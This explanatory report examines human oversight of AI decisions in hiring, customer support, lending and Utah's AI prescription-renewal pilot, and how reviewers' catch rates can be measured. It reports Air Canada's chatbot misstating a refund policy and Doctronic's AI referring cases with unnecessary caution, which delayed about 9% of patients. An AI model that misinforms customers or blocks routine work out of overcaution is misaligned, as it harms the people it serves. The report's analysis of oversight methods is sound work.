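Hiring gives better evidence of what people do because the applicants want a real job. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible and entered the experiment, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

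The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview along with a standardised test and made the decision, and applicants knew this.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews rated as comprehensive | 39% | 42% |
| Survey reports of gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

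Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely than those in the human-interview group to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of the rise in starts came from the extra offers. Applicants accepted offers at a similar rate in both groups, and those who accepted were 6% more likely to start if the AI had interviewed them. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse on interview quality, offers and retention.

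Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. Their choice is better evidence of reliance than a rating would be, but it doesn't prove that they thought the AI was better. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* notes that the AI let people book an interview sooner and that the researchers suggested convenience as a reason. Applicants with lower test scores were also more likely to choose the AI. However, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems.

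Applicants in both groups described the experience in mostly the same way. They were about equally likely to recommend the firm to a friend, though they found the AI's conversation less natural.

These results don't show that applicants would accept an AI's decision, because a person made every decision and applicants knew it. More than 90% of applicants in the two groups received no offer, and the figures on interviewer choice and offer acceptance don't show how those applicants reacted. The jobs were also entry-level, and candidates for senior posts might feel differently. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position with the recruitment firm, which had no role in the analysis.

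Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as a human-led one, eWeek reports. The paper suggests this is because recruiters reviewed human-led interviews only if they had conducted them, so they already knew the applicant. Recruiters gave AI-led interviews higher scores but put less weight on those scores and more on the language test.

### Being turned down by a person

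The most relevant evidence on rejected applicants is a pair of studies by Zhou and colleagues, summarised in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*. Adding a manager's review after an AI-based rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. This result is closer to acceptance of an adverse decision than anything in the medical experiments, but an applicant may think better of an employer for the review and still believe the rejection was wrong.

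Readers in Reis's study did not value a doctor's check, but applicants in Zhou's study did value a manager's review. This may be because a patient reading advice mainly wants it to be right, while a rejected applicant also wants fair treatment. The recruitment review cites a 1993 theory that applicants judge a selection procedure by whether it relates to the job, lets them show what they can do, treats everyone consistently, gives an explanation and treats them with respect. A manager who reviews a decision can explain it and treat the applicant with respect. An AI can be consistent by asking everyone the same questions, which may be why fewer applicants reported discrimination after an AI interview.

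These studies did not test loan refusals. A lender could do so by having an analyst read every refused application, telling a random half of the applicants about the review, and comparing how many in each half complain, appeal or apply again. As with UnitedHealth's denials, few appeals would not show that the refusals were sound.

### Klarna's faster answers

In customer support, people notice delay immediately because they are waiting in the queue. The best-known figures come from the payments company Klarna, which said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average. Klarna also said that year that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. CX Dive reported that by the time Klarna began hiring people again in 2025, response times had improved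 by 82% since the assistant's launch and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. If the 82% refers to the time taken to resolve a chat, the average before the launch was about 11 minutes.

All these figures come from Klarna, which had a commercial interest in a successful launch. They also compare different mixes of work. An assistant that takes the easy questions will be quicker than the people who get the rest.

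In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had paid too much attention to cost when organising its support, and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He did not say how Klarna had measured quality. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying that a company must make clear to customers "that there will be always a human if you want". Klarna began testing a scheme in which people answer customers remotely.

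This reversal was smaller than it sounds. Klarna hoped the remote workers would replace the few thousand outsourced human agents it already used. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first". In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

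Customer service can get faster on average while its quality falls. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company. A bot can solve the problem for 667 of them in two minutes, and the other 333 need a person. The wait for a person is three minutes, and the conversation takes 11. The table shows the total minutes per customer.

| | Bot can solve it | Needs a person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answers everyone | 14 | 14 | 14 |
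| Bot first, hand-over after 2 minutes | 2 | 16 | 6.7 |
| Bot first, hand-over after 10 minutes | 2 | 24 | 9.3 |

With an early hand-over, most customers save 12 minutes and the rest lose only two. With a late one, a third of customers, probably those with the hardest problems, lose ten minutes. The average time is still well below 14 minutes, so a company that reports only the average can present both versions as an improvement.

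### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia relied on a similar kind of figure when it planned to cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff said their workloads were rising. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to a workplace tribunal.

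The following month, the bank reversed the cuts and told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that it had been wrong to decide the jobs were no longer needed. Its first assessment had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The bank let the staff choose to keep their jobs, move to other positions in the bank, or leave.

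Even if the figure of 2,000 calls a week is accurate, it seems a weak justification for 45 redundancies. That is about 44 calls a week per job, or nine a day, so each call would have had to take most of an hour. The bank may have had other reasons, and some of the jobs may have involved more than calls. But the staff and the bank could both have been right about the numbers. If a bot answers the short calls, staff take fewer calls and a larger share of them are long, while total demand can rise for other reasons.

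### Keeping the person in the conversation

A company can also have the AI suggest replies and let the human agent decide what to send. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced such a tool. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

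Customers got answers sooner from agents who had the tool than from agents working alone, so having a person approve every output doesn't have to slow the service down. Customers were also more polite to agents with the tool and less likely to ask for a manager. This behaviour is more informative than a satisfaction score, though a customer who doesn't ask for a manager may have given up.

The study did not include an AI that answered customers by itself, so it can't show how much the agents' checking helped. A bot alone might have been much faster and made more mistakes. The tool also used a model several generations older than today's. Deployers should worry most about the drop in quality among the best agents, because it could mean that these agents accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written. If newer suggestions are better than the best agents' own replies, this drop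 should shrink, but the agents would also have fewer errors to notice.

### The refund Air Canada's chatbot promised

Without a person in the conversation, a wrong answer goes straight to the customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a normal ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the refund but did not get it, although an employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words.

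In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected what it saw as the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal did not expect a customer to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

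Staff dealt with Moffatt's claim only after Moffatt had bought the tickets, and they applied the written policy. A person with authority to honour the chatbot's promise would have settled the dispute for a few hundred dollars. A person who reviewed the chatbot's answer before it was sent might have prevented the dispute, but might also have missed the error, as the doctors who approved outdated vaccination advice did.

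The ruling gives companies a reason to control the information their bots give about money, but it helps less when customers never discover the mistake or decide that recovering C$800 is not worth a year of correspondence.

### When and how to hand over

The simplest trigger for a hand-over is a request from the customer. It doesn't depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and the EDPS warns deployers not to assume that it will. But it works only if the customer suspects something is wrong, and Moffatt had no reason to. To catch this type of error, a company needs to hand over all questions on certain subjects. An airline could send any question about a refund exception to a human agent, and a bank could do the same with frozen accounts and disputed payments.

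A bot can also transfer a customer to an agent when the conversation is failing, for instance when the customer has rephrased the same question twice. This helps people who don't know they can ask for an agent. Setting the limit at two attempts instead of six will transfer some customers unnecessarily, each of whom will take a few minutes of an agent's time.

When a human agent takes over from a bot, they need to know who the customer is, what the customer asked, what the bot has tried, and anything it has promised, since the company may be bound by that promise. If none of this reaches the agent and each customer spends two minutes repeating it, 333 hand-overs waste about 11 hours for customers and another 11 for agents.

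A human support agent can read an AI-written summary faster than a full transcript, but may then rely on the AI's description of the problem. If the summary describes a disputed payment as a "question about a charge", the agent may explain the charge instead of opening a dispute. Showing the customer's last few messages above the summary takes little space and lets the agent notice such mistakes.

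Some companies make it hard to reach a person, so customers have to guess which phrase will get the bot to transfer them. At others, the bot transfers customers to a queue that has closed for the day, and the queue sends them back to the bot. A company can be slow to notice either problem if it judges the bot by the share of conversations that end without an agent, because a customer who gives up counts as a success.

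Suppose that 700 of 1,000 conversations end without an agent, but 100 of those customers gave up. The company reports that the bot resolved 70% of conversations, when it actually resolved 60%. If the company then hides the hand-over button and another 50 customers give up, the reported figure rises to 75%, although the bot has resolved no more conversations. Some of the 150 who gave up will try again, and a count of repeat issues like Klarna's would include them. It would miss those who moved to a competitor, and their leaving might even lower the count.

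### Spain's right to a person

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), gives customers a legal right to be handed over to a person. Companies may not use answering machines or similar systems as the only way to reach them. They may still use a bot, but they must let customers ask for a person at any time from the start of the conversation. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor, who must take over in the same call or, if that would take more than three minutes, contact the customer the same working day. The company may not end a call because the wait has become too long.

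The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to El Cronista's *Por disposición de la Ley 10/2025*. It covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and companies in other sectors with at least 250 employees, annual sales above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Mora (2026), in *El Gobierno lo hace oficial*, puts the maximum fine at €1 million.

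The best-known rule sets a limit of three minutes, but its wording is unclear. Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. Mora takes this to mean that they must answer 95% of calls within that time. Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) reads it as an average over 95% of calls, which is much easier to meet. If, of 100 callers, 50 wait 30 seconds, 45 wait five minutes and five wait an hour, the average without the five longest waits is about 2.6 minutes. The company would then comply on Infobae's reading, although half its callers waited at least five minutes.

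Banks and insurers may have more freedom, because the law leaves financial services mainly to sector-specific rules, which it also amended. Those rules guarantee personal service and prohibit relying on answering machines alone, but they require an answer only as soon as the available staff and technology allow. The three-minute limit applies to financial services at most as a fallback, and the general law's audits and penalties do not apply to them. A customer whose bank card is blocked may therefore have a weaker claim to a quick answer than one whose parcel is late.

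Since 19 June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have also let consumers who are dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot ask for a person before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards.

The Spanish law deals well with systems that hide the option to reach a person or send customers in circles. A call doesn't count as answered unless the customer can explain the problem and ask for an operator. Outside finance, companies must have an external auditor check their waiting-time figures, and they can't send a satisfaction survey until they have resolved the case, so they can't collect scores while the customer is still hoping for a solution. It is too early to know how much the law will reduce waiting.

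Reaching a person doesn't guarantee that a decision will be reviewed. The operator must have suitable training, but the articles on personal service don't require them to have the authority to change anything. An operator who can only read out a loan refusal still satisfies the customer's request for a person. To get the refusal reconsidered, the customer has to rely on separate rights under data protection law.

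### Whether a human label makes users less careful

Users sometimes catch errors themselves. A customer may notice that a bill is wrong, and a patient may know that a drug made them ill last year. One objection to human review is that users will stop looking for errors if they hear that a person has checked the answer. If the reviewer catches few errors, telling users about the review could then leave them worse off.

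Whether this happens depends on three numbers. Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate, *u* the share of wrong outputs that users would catch if nobody had reviewed them, and *v* the share of the remaining errors that users catch when they see the label. Ignoring wrongful overrides, the label and the review together let more errors through than neither would when

(1 − *c*) × (1 − *v*) > 1 − *u*

Suppose users would catch 40% of errors unaided but only 20% after reading that a specialist had checked the output. The reviewer must catch more than 25% of the errors for users to be better off. At a catch rate of 33%, about what the doctors in the patient-message simulation achieved, 54% of errors get past both the reviewer and the user, compared with 60% without a review. If the reviewer approves everything without reading it, 80% get through.

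The objection depends on a weak assumption, that the label makes people less careful. In Reis's experiments, people had no more confidence in advice from AI with a doctor's involvement than in advice from AI alone, so that label may not change how carefully people check. However, the experiments measured ratings and intentions, and didn't include an error for participants to find. Researchers would have to plant mistakes in the advice and see how many people noticed them under each label to test the objection properly.

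The objection is more convincing when the deployer doesn't mention the AI. A patient who writes to a clinic may receive an AI's draft under their doctor's name. In Reis's experiments, the label that raised confidence was a doctor's name with no mention of AI. If the doctor only skimmed the draft, the patient trusts it more than they should. Telling the patient that AI wrote the first version would probably lower their confidence, which would be a benefit in this case.

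Refusals are different because the people affected often can't check them. A rejected borrower doesn't see the model or other applicants' files, and can do little except appeal. If the label cuts the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal from 10% to 5%, and all their appeals succeed, a reviewer has to catch only a little over 5% of the wrong refusals to make up for the lost appeals. Most people who actually review the decisions should catch that many, but a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds may not.

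A deployer can reduce the risk by describing the check precisely. A patient can act on "A nurse checked the dose against your record but did not see your recent test results," but not on "reviewed by our clinical team." The precise version may inspire less confidence, so a deployer with a weak review has a reason to prefer the vague one.

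## Testing the review step and deciding when to relax it

A deployer can describe its human review precisely only if it knows how well the review works. The figure it is most likely to have is the override rate, because review software logs every override, but that rate alone is a poor guide to reviewers' performance.

### Two lenders with the same override rate

Suppose two lenders each use AI for 1,000 loan decisions, and the reviewers at each override 20 of them, or 2%.

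| | Accurate model, careful reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 20 | 150 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 18 | 15 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers spoil | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Errors after review | 4 | 140 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell these lenders apart.

### Measures that tell them apart

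The most direct measure of the review step is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. Careful reviewers would catch about nine in ten, and inattentive ones about one in ten.

A blind second review measures real errors instead of planted ones. The deployer gives a random sample of approved files to another reviewer, who sees neither the AI's output nor the original decision, and a senior panel settles disagreements. Suppose reviewers approved 9,800 of 10,000 AI outputs and overrode the other 200. If the panel finds six errors in a sample of 200 approvals, the error rate is 3%, which implies about 294 missed errors among all the approvals. If the panel also finds that 150 of the overrides were right, the reviewers caught 150 of about 444 errors, a catch rate of 34%. The estimate is rough, since six errors in 200 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to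 6%. It also leaves out mistakes that both reviewers make.

Time per case is easy to record. It can reveal reviews too short for anyone to have read the file, but it can't confirm that a file was read. Averages can hide the short reviews. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on half the files and almost six minutes on the rest averages about three minutes, which looks acceptable. Checking whether longer files take longer is more useful. A claims examiner who spends 40 seconds on both a two-page file and a 60-page file is probably not reading the longer one.

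Successful appeals reveal errors that got past both the AI and the reviewer, and they are a good source of ideas for seeded errors. But few people appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their favour, such as the approval of a loan they can't repay.

None of these measures directly shows whether the review step improves decisions. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of human oversight in high-risk uses. It argued that if oversight can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in its current form. A deployer can run a small trial of this kind on old cases with known answers. Some reviewers see the AI's output and others don't, and the deployer compares both groups' decisions with those of the AI alone.

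### How to plant an error safely

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener either reports a threat or clears the bag. The software then reveals that the image was fake and records the result, and the screener looks at the real bag again. The test uses no real weapon and delays the passenger by a few seconds.

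A lender can adapt the method to AI outputs in these steps:

1. List the mistakes the AI really makes, using complaints, appeals and random samples.
2. Copy a closed file whose right answer is known, replace the personal details, and attach a wrong AI recommendation of one of those kinds.
3. Put the file in the normal queue at a random time, with nothing on the screen to distinguish it.
4. Count the error as caught only if the reviewer's final decision corrects it. In the patient-message simulation, some doctors edited a draft and left its error in.
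5. Tell the reviewer the result soon afterwards, and explain the error if they missed it.

The lender must make sure that a planted error never leads to a real decision if a reviewer misses it. The safest test file uses an invented applicant, with an address and account that the lender controls. The file should also carry a marker that reviewers can't see, and the software that sends letters and payments should reject any file with that marker, whatever the reviewer clicked. Staff should test this block before planting the first error, then check daily that it stopped every test file. The block must also keep test files out of reports to credit agencies and the data used to retrain the model, which are easy to overlook.

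Planting a wrong recommendation in a real applicant's file would be more realistic than inventing an applicant, but it delays a real decision, and a single software fault could cause a wrongful refusal. With an invented applicant, a loan officer who would have found the error by calling about a drop in income can't do so unless a colleague plays the applicant.

Reviewers should know that the lender plants errors, but not where. If the results affect their pay or jobs, they may start looking for signs that a file is fake instead of reading it. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may improve reviewers' attention. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and planted errors make up another 1% of the queue, reviewers face about twice as many errors. They may therefore catch a smaller share than the test measured once the lender stops planting errors.

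### What 60 seeded errors can show

Suppose reviewers catch 36 of 60 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 60%, but another 60 seeds would probably give a somewhat different figure. With a catch rate *c* measured on *n* seeds, an approximate 95% interval is

*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

For 36 out of 60, or 60%, this gives a range of roughly 48% to 72%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many seeds, so 240 seeds would narrow it to about 54% to 66%.

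The wider interval may be good enough to decide whether to keep full review. If reviewers wrongly override 1% of the AI's correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors when the AI is wrong in more than 2.0% of cases at a catch rate of 48%, or more than 1.4% at a catch rate of 72%. A lender whose model is wrong 5% of the time should keep reviewing at either catch rate.

But sixty seeds are far too few to rank individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each would get six, and one who caught four could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

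The mix of planted errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a deployer plants 30 wrong figures and 30 omissions, and reviewers catch 25 of the wrong figures and 11 of the omissions. The overall catch rate is 60%. But if nine in ten of the AI's real errors are omissions, reviewers will catch only about 41% of its errors. The deployer should therefore report the catch rate for each type of error and weight the average by how often each type occurs. Blind second reviews are still needed because the deployer can't plant a type of error that nobody has thought of.

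### Utah's plan for reducing review

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label, and the system checks the prescription against pharmacy records. A chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled drugs.

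News reports overstated the size of the initial check. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed terms require review for the first 250 patients overall (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the terms the same way.

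In October, Utah approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the plan's terms.

| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
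| Doctor reviews a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

A person reviews only the first batch. In the middle phase, a doctor may find a mistake after the patient has started taking the tablets.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must show "consistent safety", not just finish a batch, before doctors stop checking renewals in advance. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure the system must reach. A figure set in advance would make it harder for either side to decide afterwards that the results were good enough.

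### The first results

The first five months of results, published in May, came from Doctronic's own doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information. A second doctor then reviewed these cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

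The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The second doctor agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the questioned cases, so doctors evidently differ a good deal over what counts as enough information. Another doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved, and a blind second review of those renewals would show how many.

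The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral too cautious in 31% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome", but it meant that about 9% of all patients who asked for a renewal had to wait for a doctor unnecessarily.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

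In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused, saying that a doctor reviewed every renewal and the programme was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". This argument depends on how often the doctors catch the AI's mistakes, which none of the agreement's benchmarks measures. Doctronic could measure it with invented patients, such as one who takes a blood thinner and mentions unusual bruising.

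The state tightened the rules for some drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list of about 190 medicines. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it proposed sending the case to a doctor if there was any sign of bleeding. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list.

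The memorandum also makes the fair point that in ordinary clinics, a covering doctor often approves renewals from a queue after only a limited look at recent test results, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. Missed medication also does harm, so a pilot that delays every renewal to avoid rare mistakes could leave patients worse off. But the memorandum concedes that a full medical record helps most in long-term illness, and that a chatbot lacks some of the information that a doctor or local pharmacist would have.

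After about seven months, Doctronic's pilot in Utah was still in its initial phase, and the state had begun an independent review. Doctronic's founders had said the system could serve tens of thousands of patients in its first year, so either far fewer people used it or the state did not automatically advance the pilot after 250 patients. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah has also brought in outside evaluators. A doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

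### What 250 clean checks prove

Suppose doctors had checked 250 renewals and found nothing wrong. If the AI's true error rate is *p*, the chance that all 250 are correct is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Dividing three by the number of checks gives approximately the same limit. At a 1.2% error rate, a service that issues 10,000 renewals a year would get 120 of them wrong. Finding no errors among Nolla's 100 patients would still allow an error rate of about 3%, though a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug.

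The calculation assumes that doctors notice every error. If they catch 60%, a clean batch of 250 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2%. If they catch a third, as the doctors in the patient-message simulation did, that limit rises to 3.6%. A deployer that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate therefore can't calculate the limit from a clean batch.

The batch also gives little evidence about individual drugs. With 190 medicines, 250 renewals average little more than one each. A drug that makes up 2% of renewals would appear about five times, and five correct renewals are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Checking 250 in each class, as the news reports described, would give much better protection, but the agreement lists at least nine classes, so this would take at least 2,250 checks. Releasing low-risk drugs such as antihistamines from review early, and checking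 blood thinners until they have an error-free record of their own, would take fewer checks.

The deployer also has to fix the batch size in advance. If it restarts the count after every error until it gets 250 correct renewals in a row, even a poor system will eventually pass.

Once reviewers check only a sample, the number of cases they check matters more than the percentage. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month and 1% were wrong, a 5% sample would have only about a 40% chance of including an error. At 20,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would be 1,000 cases, which is ample. A small service should therefore set a minimum number of checks. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a return to full review, such as one error that could have put a patient in hospital.

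### Why a new model restarts the count

A new version of a model may make fewer errors overall but still fail on cases that the old one handled well, so the deployer can't add the new version's first 50 correct outputs to the old one's 250. Changing the instructions or the approval threshold can also cause new failures.

Utah's agreement has no clause that restarts its count of patients when the system is updated, even though regular updates are expected under the agreement. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system approved every case in which doctors had called its decision overly cautious, the share it recommends for renewal would rise from 72% to about 81%. About one in nine of these renewals would be of a kind that the AI had previously declined to recommend. In a commentary described by TechTarget,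 Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned that vendors may change a tool significantly after approval without the changes receiving the same scrutiny.

Restarting the full count after every small update would be expensive and might discourage a company from fixing known faults. A deployer can reduce the cost by running the new version on old cases and having reviewers check only the results that changed, though some new cases always need checking too. Reusing old cases works well for a credit model that reads a fixed file but less well for Doctronic, because a new chatbot may ask different questions and get answers that the old transcripts don't contain.

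### Financial regulators' doubts

Some financial regulators doubt that human review should be the main control. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

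There is a good case for this view. A bank that handles thousands of payments a minute can't have a person read each one, and a reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends adds little protection. A senior manager who is accountable for the results has a reason to test the model, limit what it can do and find out whether reviewers catch its errors.

But accountability works only after someone discovers the harm. If wrongly refused applicants never learn that the model made a mistake, nobody will hold the manager accountable. Accountability also doesn't exempt a bank from laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR. An accountable manager still has to choose controls, and several controls don't require a person to approve every case.

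### Limits, reversals, delays and audits

A limit on amounts caps what one mistake can cost. For example, a support bot might refund up to €50 by itself and pass larger claims to an agent. But a fault that caused 10,000 wrong refunds could still cost €500,000, so the company also needs a daily limit on total refunds. The amount is a better measure of the company's loss than the customer's, since being wrongly refused €40 can matter a great deal to someone who has no other money that week.

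A deployer can also restrict the AI to reversible actions. A bank's system might block a suspicious transfer but leave any decision to close the account to an analyst. This helps only if someone notices mistakes and reverses them quickly. Uber's temporary suspensions were reversible, but a driver could not earn through the app in the meantime. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription renewal, but it cannot undo the effects of doses the patient has already taken.

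Delaying a decision's effect gives people time to object. An insurer could send a customer a letter saying that it will cancel their policy in 14 days and explaining how to challenge the cancellation. The customer may have information that the system lacks, such as that a payment went to the wrong account. A delay doesn't protect customers who don't open the letter, and it is useless for urgent decisions. If the insurer also delays claim payments, customers with valid claims have to wait.

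Later audits can find patterns that no single case reveals. The UK regulator, for example, found recruitment tools that guessed applicants' gender from their names. An audit comes too late for the people already affected unless the deployer then contacts them and corrects its decisions. It can also miss rare errors, for the same reason that a small monthly sample does.

These controls work better together. A bank might let its AI block transfers but not close accounts, tell customers at once when a transfer is blocked, and have an analyst audit 300 blocks a month. The analyst would check far fewer cases than under full review, and customers whose genuine payments were blocked would have a quick way to release them.

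### AI as the second checker

A deployer can also reverse the usual order and have AI check a person's decision. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult that reads what the clinician enters in the patient's record and alerts them if something may be wrong. The clinician can ignore the alert.

OpenAI and Penda studied the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. Clinicians randomly assigned to use it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though most errors remained. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the paper on the study, estimates that across all of Penda's clinics the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000 visits each year. The effect grew after Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool, so installing an alert system was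 not enough by itself.

UCSF's *Editor's Pick* notes that OpenAI funded the study and that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The measured benefit was larger when AI models graded the visits than when doctors did. Doctronic's agreement provides for AI grading of every patient conversation. Any deployer that uses AI to grade its own reviews should also have doctors grade a sample, to see whether the AI is too generous.

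A later randomised trial of AI Consult, covering more than 9,600 people at 16 Kenyan clinics, measured patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Experienced clinicians who did not know who had used the tool judged that its users wrote better notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Many common illnesses get better on their own, and the researchers say that detecting a modest effect on hospital stays or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. A deployer that shows its reviewers catch more errors has therefore not yet shown how much harm they prevent.

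If a person decides first and the AI then flags possible errors, the AI can't anchor the person's initial judgement, and a false alarm usually wastes only the time it takes to dismiss. But this arrangement misses errors that both make, and clinicians may become less careful if they treat the absence of an alert as approval. It also saves little labour, because a person still does the whole job, so it suits a clinic that wants better care but not a lender that bought AI to process applications with fewer staff.
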